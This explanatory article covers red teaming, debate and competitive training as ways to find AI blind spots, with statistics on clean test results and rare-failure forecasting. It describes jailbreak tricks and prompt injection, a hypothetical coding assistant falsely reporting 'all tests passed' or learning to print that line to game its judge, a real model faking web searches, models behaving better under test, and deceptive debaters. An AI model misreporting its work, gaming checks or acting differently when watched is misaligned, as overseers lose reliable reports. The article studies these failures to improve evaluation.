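# Red teaming, debate and competitive training as ways to find the blind spots of an AI model

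## Red teaming, debate and competitive training explained

Red teaming, debate and competitive training are three ways of finding an AI model's failures by giving it an opponent. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately search for inputs that make the model fail. In debate, two models argue against each other, and a person or another model decides which one won. Competitive training changes the model as well as testing it, because the model is rewarded during training for beating an opponent that is also being trained. All three are based on the idea that someone with a motive to find faults will find more than someone who only checks for them. It is harder to determine how far finding faults, or searching and finding none, can support a claim that a model is safe.

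Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours in its Cold War simulations for the US government, where red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test the security of classified systems, and in 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Debate is a much newer method, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. They borrowed the training method from programs that had become very strong at Go, chess, shogi and the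 video game Dota 2 through self-play, which is competitive training in which one model plays both sides. They also treat the board-game program AlphaZero as a kind of debater. Each move is a claim, each countermove is an objection, and the rules of Go determine the winner, so a novice who can count the score can tell who won.

### Blind spots, and why benchmarks miss them

The opponent looks for blind spots, which are classes of inputs or situations where a model fails and its ordinary tests do not reveal the failure. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) studies a narrower version of the idea in classifiers. Its "unknown unknowns" are inputs on which a model is highly confident and wrong, such as pictures of white dogs in the paper's example. They usually arise because the training data do not represent the inputs the model receives in use. *Facility Locations Utility for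 Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) adds other causes, such as a model too limited to express the necessary distinction.

AI models are usually tested with benchmarks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, describes as fixed sets of tasks designed to represent real-world use. Benchmark designers write down the inputs they expect, but a model's blind spots often involve inputs that are only slightly different. The review cites work in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get round a model's safety training. It also cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

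Benchmarks are also small, so choosing better inputs would not solve the whole problem. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the evaluation can therefore happen every day in use, even if the designers sampled perfectly. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also finds that current safety benchmarks do not quantify the probability of real-world hazards, so a good score cannot be converted into a failure rate.

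A hypothetical coding assistant edits a programmer's code, runs the project's tests and writes a short report on each task. In 1 task out of 10,000, it reports "all tests passed" when a test failed or the tests never ran. A benchmark of 1,000 tasks will most likely contain no such case, so the assistant will get a perfect record. If the assistant handles a million tasks a day, it will make about a hundred false reports daily.

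False reports that occur at a rate of 1 in 10,000 may be scattered at random over all tasks, or they may cluster. Suppose that 1 project in 5,000 has tests so slow that they hit a time limit before printing a result, and that the assistant reports success in half of these. The overall rate is the same, but an opponent now has a pattern to discover.

### A round of red teaming

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a kind of red-teaming exercise in which testers are told what the model is not supposed to do and then prompt it repeatedly, trying different strategies. The model receives only the input, but the attacker sees each reply and can adapt the next attempt to it, which is not possible with a fixed benchmark. A language model can also act as the attacker. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) recounts early work in which Perez and colleagues showed that one model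 can generate test cases that expose harmful behaviour in another.

Two kinds of attack come up often. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, for instance by adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's". A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to hijack the agent.

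After each attempt, a judge decides whether it succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the judge as a function *J*(*R*; *P*) that takes the model's response *R* and the original harmful request *P* and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that score 1. The judge may be a person, another model or a crude text match, and it can be wrong. A campaign therefore produces a set of inputs that appear to make the model fail, usually with a success rate.

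A red-teamer testing the coding assistant would plant broken tests, write misleading log messages, or make the test suite very slow. The results are unusually easy to judge because, as *Human-on-the-Bridge* points out, a program can check whether an action that an agent claims to have taken appears in the record of its actions, so nobody has to rely on another model's opinion. A handful of attempts will expose the fault if the false reports cluster in slow projects and the red-teamer thinks to test those. But if the false reports are scattered at random, a thousand clever attempts may do no better than a thousand ordinary tasks. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that when a failure emerges only in rare situations, it is often unclear how to look for it.

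### A round of debate

Irving and colleagues define a game in which two models receive a question and each states an answer. The models then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The judge's instruction might be to choose whichever model said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so whatever raises one model's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount.

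Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow this one line of argument until one side has no answer left, rather than survey everything there is to say about holidays. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, she should lose, because Bali was a sufficient reply to her first answer. The hope that such short exchanges lead to the truth depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call empirical.

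Debate can be used to check one of the coding assistant's reports. One model defends the claim "all tests passed", and the other wins only by convincing the judge that the claim is false. The test log may run to tens of thousands of lines, far more than the judge will read, but the opponent only needs to reveal the line with the failed test. Debate about material the judge cannot see works only if the revealed pieces are genuine, so the debaters must not be able to forge that line. If the log is accurate, the judge can reach the right verdict by reading very little of it.

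The verdict covers only one task, though. Debate can't pick the bad report out of 10,000, so the developer must either hold a debate over every report or already suspect this one. The opponent may also have the same blind spot. If it too mistakes a cut-off log for a successful run, it will have no good objection to make.

### A round of competitive training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the outputs that received higher rewards. In competitive training, the reward comes from a contest. For example, an attacker model writes a task, a defender model responds, and a judge scores the response. The training algorithm then updates the attacker towards tasks that caused failures and the defender towards responses that scored well. The attacker learns from the results of its attempts, but the defender sees only the current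 task when it responds. The next round starts with the two updated models, and at the end of training the developer has a retrained defender.

Competitive training is more specific than adversarial training, the general name for training a model to resist attacks, because adversarial training can use a fixed list of old attacks. It also overlaps with debate. The 2018 debate proposal was to train a model through self-play, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, the model can answer without an opponent. According to OpenAI's 2018 post *AI safety via debate*, debate supplies a training signal for complicated goals but does not guarantee robustness when inputs change or an adversary designs them.

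With the coding assistant, the attacker will at first win only by luck, and at 1 failure in 10,000 it may wait a long time for its first reward. If slow projects are the weak point, those early wins train the attacker to write more of them, until the assistant has failed often enough to learn to report a timeout as a timeout. The attacker then gets no reward from slow projects and has to look for another weakness. If the failures are scattered, the attacker has no such pattern to learn. The outcome depends heavily on the judge, because both models adapt to whatever it rewards. If the judge accepts a printed line saying "all tests passed" as proof, the assistant may learn to print the line.

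### Four claims

Suppose that the developer has run one of these methods on the coding assistant. What may the developer now assert? Four claims need separating, in rising order of strength:

1. A failure exists: at least once, the assistant reported "all tests passed" when they had not.
2. The failure occurs at a certain rate: it happens in about 1 of every 10,000 tasks of a stated kind.
3. No failure of this kind exists: the assistant never misreports test results.
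4. The model is safe for this use: a given company can rely on the assistant for its software.

A single reproducible example is enough to show that a model has a blind spot, and red teaming is the natural way to find such an example. A debate verdict can show the same thing only if the judge decided that case correctly.

A failure rate depends on the set of tasks over which it is measured. In the clustered version of the example, a red team that tries only slow projects records an attack success rate of 50 per cent, while programmers meet the fault once in 10,000 tasks. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of the red team's attempts and the second is a share of the tasks programmers actually bring. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate is meaningful only relative to a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which goals the attacker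 pursues and under what conditions the attacker works. The definition of success also has to be sensible. They note that defining unsafe behaviour as any response containing the word "hibiscus" would be precise but useless. To learn how often the assistant misleads programmers, the developer has to sample a very large number of their actual tasks. Debates over a random sample of reports could also yield a rate, but it would include the judge's mistakes.

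Showing that a model has no fault is harder still, because a test or campaign that finds no failure may have missed a fault that nobody thought to look for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that bugs frequently evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda on which more than 100 conference participants gave feedback, treats the worst behaviour found in an assessment as typically no more than a lower bound on the worst possible. Finding no failure still has some value, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that this value can be calculated. There are even proofs for debate, though they concern idealised players.

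The claim that a model is safe for a particular use differs from the other claims in kind as well as in strength. Either it or the claim that a failure is absent can be true without the other. A company whose own server reruns every test may be able to tolerate 1 false report in 10,000, while an assistant that never misreports a test might still delete the wrong files. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes in its glossary between verification, which means giving grounds for thinking that a system meets its specification, and validation, which means assessing whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A search for failures helps mostly with verification. To show that the system is safe for a use, a developer needs a wider argument that also covers the setting and the other safeguards, which engineers call a safety case.

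Unlike red teaming and debate, competitive training changes the assistant itself. The training may well have removed the false reports, but the new assistant still needs testing. Failure rates measured on the old assistant no longer apply, and a high score against the training partner shows only that this partner has stopped winning.

Evidence on how much each method can uncover comes from several sources. Researchers use statistical theory to calculate which failure rates are implausible after a given number of trials without a failure, and game theory to work out what perfect debaters would do. Attack campaigns provide examples of faults that people and programs have found in real models. Some researchers deliberately train faults into models to count how many a search recovers, or stage debates over questions whose answers they already know. Others compare models before and after training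 against an opponent. For frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, researchers can also compare what testers found before release with what went wrong in use.

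## What a clean test result proves

Suppose the developer runs the coding assistant on 520 tasks and finds no false report. How much this clean result proves depends on how often a faulty assistant would produce the same result. If the assistant misreports a share *p* of tasks, the probability of no false report is 1 − *p* for one randomly chosen task and (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* independent tasks. An assistant that misreports 1 task in 10,000 would therefore pass this test with probability 0.9999⁵²⁰, or about 95% of the time.

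### The rule of three

The same formula shows which fault rates a clean result makes implausible. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate they would not reject satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, this rate is about 3/*n*. Kaur credits this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Doctors have long used it. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who read of an operation with no complications or who have not yet had a disaster themselves.

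For 520 clean tasks, the upper bound on the rate of false reports is 0.57 per cent, or 1 in 174. At a million tasks a day, the assistant could make about 5,700 false reports daily and still be consistent with the test. The developer needs about 30,000 clean tasks (29,956 exactly) to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of clean tasks can establish that the assistant never misreports a test.

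A developer who always calculates the 95 per cent bound in this way will be right at least 95 per cent of the time, but this particular assistant's fault rate does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being below the bound. That probability depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test, which Bayesian statisticians express as a prior distribution over possible fault rates. When a test finds no failures, the choice of prior matters a lot. After 520 clean tasks, a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives an average fault rate of 1 in 522. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives 1 in 1,042.

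*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore recommends putting background knowledge into the prior, and warns that using the 95 per cent bound as a cautious estimate can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose that an old assistant is known to misreport 1 task in 200. A new one has misreported none of 520 tasks, which gives a bound of 1 in 174 and makes it look worse. A developer comparing these figures would keep the old assistant, although an assistant with the old one's error rate would complete 520 tasks without a misreport only 7 per cent of the time.

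### How far a clean result should move a belief

Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, and Kaur's July 2026 preprint turns the old bound into a rule for deciding what a test can certify. The mathematics is elementary, as the preprint itself stresses. It compares two hypotheses, one on which the model fails at an unacceptable rate *p* and one on which it fails at an acceptable rate *rp*. The examples set *r* to 0.5, so that the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of that result under the bad hypothesis divided by its probability under the good one:

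Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

The new odds of the bad hypothesis are its prior odds multiplied by Λ₀. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. Kaur also expresses the strength of evidence in bits, where each bit changes the odds by a factor of two.

The worked case uses 520 prompts because AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520. The table gives Kaur's figures in bits and the resulting probability of the worse rate, assuming both hypotheses start at 50 per cent.

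| Rates compared | Evidence from a clean result | Probability of the worse rate afterwards | Evidence from exactly one failure | Probability of the worse rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 3.78 bits | 7% | 2.77 bits | 13% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.38 bits | 44% | 0.63 bits | 61% |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.04 bits | 49% | 0.96 bits | 66% |

A clean test result is informative only if a flaw would cause failures often enough for the test to be expected to find one. If the flaw would cause failures in 1 per cent of cases, a clean result is good evidence that the model doesn't have it. At 0.1 per cent, the result is very weak evidence, and at the coding assistant's rate of 1 in 10,000, it is almost no evidence.

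Kaur calculates that a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the failure rate is ln(1/*r*) / [2*n*(1 − *r*)]. For 520 prompts this is 0.133 per cent, or about 1 in 750. The clean result is stronger evidence above that rate, and a single failure is stronger below it, by a factor of 1.7 at 0.1 per cent and about 26 at 1 in 10,000.

In the top row of the table, a single failure *lowers* the probability of the worse rate from 50 to 13 per cent. A model that failed 1 per cent of the time would fail about five times in 520 prompts, so one failure favours the better rate. Kaur notes that this reversal begins at twice the crossing rate, here about 0.27 per cent. Above that point, a clean result and a single failure both favour the better rate, so the clean result has no contrary evidence to outweigh. The comparison concerns only rates, not the claim that the assistant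 never misreports a test.

Kaur uses how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be to set how far the odds must move before a developer may call the model safe. If a regulator regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts from even odds, the clean result must cut the odds of the bad hypothesis a hundredfold. That takes 915 clean trials for a fault rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 for 0.1 per cent and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. These figures are higher than the rule of three gives, partly because the standard is stricter and partly because it is harder to tell a fault rate from half that rate than from zero.

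There is also a limit on how many trials anyone can afford. With at most *N* trials, and a required likelihood ratio of τ, no clean result can meet the standard if the failure rate is below roughly

−ln τ / [*N*(1 − *r*)]

Kaur sets *N* at 100,000. A clean result then cannot even halve the odds of a failure rarer than about 1 in 72,000. For a hundredfold cut, the limit is about 1 in 11,000, and the coding assistant's fault is just common enough to meet it. Kaur concludes that developers should stop building larger benchmarks for failures rarer than the limit and rely on other kinds of evidence.

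The figure of 100,000 is a debatable assumption about cost, though. It may be too high if an expert in biological weapons has to read every answer. It is too low where a program can judge the results, as with the coding assistant, because the developer can run tasks until the computing budget runs out. The argument that some limit exists is much stronger than the argument for any particular number.

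Current safety benchmarks fall well short of even 100,000 prompts. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100, and a model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time would still have a 12 per cent chance of passing it without a single failure. On StrongREJECT, another of the eight, which has 313 prompts, the chance would be 73 per cent. If a model fails 1 per cent of the time, 299 prompts are enough to bring its chance of passing without a failure below 5 per cent, and seven of the eight benchmarks have at least that many. Comparing two models takes more prompts. If one fails 1 per cent of the time and the other half as often, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

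### Clean results from skilled attackers

The calculation so far treats each trial as a draw from a fixed list. Red-teamers may need far fewer attempts to find a failure. Kaur extends the formula by replacing the two failure rates with the attacker's two success rates: *q*₁, the probability that a campaign produces a failure if the model is unsafe, and *q*₀, the same probability if the model is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of *n* campaigns that produce no failure is [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ.

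If a campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9. That cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a failure rate of 0.1 per cent. But if the campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of both unsafe and acceptable models, the ratio is 1 and a failed campaign provides no evidence. An attack success rate alone does not distinguish these cases. Whether such rates are comparable between studies is a separate question.

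Suppose a red-teamer gives the coding assistant ten different projects with very slow tests and gets ten honest reports. If the assistant misreported the results for half of such projects, the probability of ten honest reports would be 1 in 1,024, so the developer can say with some confidence that slow projects are not the problem. But if false reports occurred at random in 1 task in 10,000, the same ten attempts would come out clean 99.9 per cent of the time, so the developer can say almost nothing about the overall rate.

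The figures of 0.9 and 0.1 are illustrations, as Kaur says, and real values are hard to obtain. To estimate *q*₁, a tester needs a model known to have the fault and must count how often the campaign finds it. Some researchers have done this by planting failures in models, but a rate measured on one planted fault applies to an unknown fault only if the two are about equally hard to find. To estimate *q*₀, the tester needs a model known to be acceptable, which is close to what the testing was supposed to establish.

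Counting trials correctly is also difficult. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has made one trial in Kaur's sense. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Entering the 100 prompts into the formula as 100 independent trials would greatly overstate what the campaign has shown.

### When the trials are not like use

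Fixed benchmarks have the same independence problem in a milder form. Their writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones. If the developer took all 520 coding tasks from ten projects, the test would have only ten chances to include a slow one, and an assistant with the slow-project fault would pass more than 99 per cent of the time.

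Published results often leave out what a reader would need for this correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and about half of the responses to one of the four prompts were bad. The card gives the share of prompts with a problem, but users receive responses, and nobody can work out the share of bad responses from the published numbers.

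A clean result bounds only the rate of failures that the judge would have recognised. If the judge catches half of the false reports, the observed failure rate is half the true one, and the developer needs 60,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000 to support the same bound.

The most serious assumption is that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the model receives in use. Without some link between the two, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in use, however many trials it contains, because all the failures may occur on inputs that the test almost never samples but users send constantly. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the real queries came from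 ordinary users and benchmarks of harmful requests are supposed to resemble attacks.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, object to inferring reliability from a limited set of tests. Even a simple program has far more possible paths than anyone can run, so a reliability figure requires an assumption about how errors are distributed over the untested paths. They argue that the same is true of a language model's responses. The objection seems right for fixed benchmarks, but it largely doesn't apply to a random sample of real tasks, because such a sample hits each kind of failure as often as users do, however the failures are distributed. Inferring reliability from the sample still requires assuming that future tasks will resemble the past tasks it was drawn from.

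OpenAI has tried to take such a sample before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with real ChatGPT conversations, stripped of identifying details. They cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and after release the researchers repeat the count on real traffic. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time. OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54 per cent of the time on the same categories. Most of the simulation's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

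The worst forecast for the GPT-5.4 model was much further off. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. An error of that size would turn a bound of 1 in 10,000 into about 1 in 480. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so matching the prompts was not enough to make the forecasts accurate. Overall, the simulation was no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, although it was usually more accurate for the rates that changed a lot.

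OpenAI says in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it has started using simulated deployment alongside red teaming in its safety reviews. Using both makes sense because even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations will miss it about 90 per cent of the time.

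A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use. More trials do not help in that case, because they all measure the model's behaviour under test. Even 30,000 clean results could all have this cause.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

All these calculations reduce each trial to a yes or a no. But a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a query that produced a safe answer once may produce a harmful one on another attempt. To get more information from each query, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, define its elicitation probability as the probability that a randomly drawn answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries with no failures still yields 1,000 elicitation probabilities, and some will be higher than others.

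Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

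The forecast uses the largest elicitation probabilities in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then assume that among the highest scores the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the top 1 per cent begins at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1 per cent at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5, so another tenfold increase takes it to about 2.7 and the next to about 1.8. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, the developer should expect the worst query to produce the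 behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test produced it more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the results from larger ones. Forecasts of the worst query among 90,000, based on 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86 per cent of the time. Over all the settings, which included tests of only 100 queries, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about a factor of 50. The forecasts were too low, underestimating the risk, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

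In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a computer can calculate that quickly, instead of the probability of any harmful answer. The same instructions in a different word order did not count. In a smaller test, they drew repeated answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The forecasts there were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and in 75 per cent of cases they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

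Angell and colleagues avoid the need for the shortcut by using importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers much more often. They then sample from that version and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, that answer counts for a thousandth. They can then estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability", and ordinary attack methods leave out the weighting needed for that estimate.

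The better measurements also showed that the probabilities depend heavily on wording. When another model paraphrased the requests without trying to make them more effective, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from less than 1 in a million to 0.19. A developer who had measured only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst query in an unseen set. Their forecasts were close, but the test was easy. They split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 requests at random, using 30 per cent to make the forecast and 70 per cent to check it, so the second set was little more than twice the size of the first, and wordings of the same request could appear in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

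*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model produces rare, extreme behaviour, using only the model's replies. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those that draw the most extreme replies, generates similar prompts from them and repeats. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, because the shares multiply. With as few as 200 prompts, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long output. They caution that the results are reference measures, not estimates of how often users will meet the problem, because the prompts are strings of tokens selected through another model's vocabulary. The method also needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of a reply. A report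 of "all tests passed" is either true or false, so the developer would have to find a warning sign that comes in degrees and select prompts by that.

Jones and colleagues in effect get around Kaur's limit by adding an assumption about the tail, the small share of queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives this assumption some support. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three known patterns, and the straight line belongs to one of them, the Gumbel distribution. The case for the Gumbel rests mainly on an analogy with how language models improve during training and on the success of the forecasts. But the forecasts worked over at most three powers of ten, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use covers six. The researchers also drew test and deployment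 queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's replies.

Even with those conditions met, the straight line holds only if the worst queries in use are more extreme versions of the worst queries in the test. The slow-project fault breaks this condition. If 1 project in 5,000 is slow, a test of 1,000 projects has about an 82 per cent chance of containing none. All ten highest scores will then come from ordinary projects, where the assistant may be very unlikely to misreport anything. The line fitted to those scores does not show that the probability of misreporting jumps to one half in a slow project.

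## What the theory of two-player games promises

An opponent who knows that slow projects confuse the coding assistant can choose one rather than wait for one to turn up in a sample. Game theorists study the extreme case of this advantage, in which both players always make the best available move. Their theorems cover failures far too rare for any test to sample, but only when the players and judges meet the theorems' assumptions.

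### One step for the judge to check

The central theorem about debate, from the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, concerns a judge limited to polynomial time. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. For a question 100 symbols long, the cube is a million steps, which any laptop can manage, whereas a procedure that needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps would in practice never finish. The theorem also involves PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Long calculations can fit into little memory, because a counter of only 100 bits can run through 2¹⁰⁰ values. Working out who wins a turn-limited game of Go under perfect play is a PSPACE problem.

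According to the theorem, for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer, provided that the number of statements can grow with the length of the question. A judge working alone can answer only the questions it can work out for itself. With one helper, it can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check once found, as with a sudoku. Adding an opponent extends the judge's range further, because each additional turn of objection and reply moves it up one level in the polynomial hierarchy.

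Suppose that Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,024 steps, and that the judge has time to check only one. They agree on the starting point. Alice states her result and what the computer's memory held after step 512. If her result is wrong, there is an error in the second half if this midpoint is right, and in the first half if it is wrong. Bob names the half he disputes, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after ten halvings, a single step remains, which the judge checks. If Alice's result was wrong and Bob chose correctly each time, this step starts from a correct state and ends in a wrong one, so she loses. If her result was right, she can give the true midpoint every time, and Bob never reaches a bad step.

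Twenty halvings are enough for a million steps, and sixty for a billion billion. The method works only if the calculation gives the same result every time and each intermediate state is short enough to write down.

Bob also has to know the correct midpoint. With 1,024 steps he can rerun the calculation, but with 2¹⁰⁰ steps no real computer could. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy because they do not expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

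### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. This is called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that some step must be wrong, and almost any step the judge checks is correct.

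Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Bob can show that it has prime factors, because a quick test proves that it is not itself prime. Alice claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these is false, but Bob cannot tell which without learning something about the factors, and nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. He has to guess, and to guess again each time Alice splits a claim.

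Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, since Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by their physics questions, because for every one they had been studying, they could build an obfuscated argument that they couldn't tell from an honest one. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong, then argues that the answer follows from it. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the answer. Honest arguments looked much the same. Two that they had expanded less than halfway already contained about 30 claims each, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

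The 2018 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would factor the number. For debaters with limited computing power, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a debater could find a flaw by searching at random. Such a search can work when the argument is small, or when only a large number of flaws could make it wrong.

### Writing the whole argument down

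*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers only arguments that a debater can search completely. Its protocol is doubly efficient because the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge needs far less. In the 1,024-step dispute, Alice writes out every step. Bob checks them all and points to one that he says is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. Alice cannot hide the error behind a hard sub-problem, because she has already written out every step. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is.

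The protocol also has a version for questions on which human judgements vary. In one example, Alice reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. She excludes a study as flawed and estimates that three quarters of human raters would agree. If Bob objects, the raters vote, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

Tiny errors in many steps can add up to a wrong conclusion, so this version also assumes that if the probabilities of the individual judgements shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K*δ, for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves work only when *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument of a million steps, *K* must be well below 1,000.

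The larger restriction is that the debaters must be able to produce a complete argument that a person could in principle check from beginning to end. The coding assistant's claim "all tests passed" has such an argument, since the test log records each result. But Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justifiably confident of many answers for which they could not write down an argument that a layperson could follow step by step.

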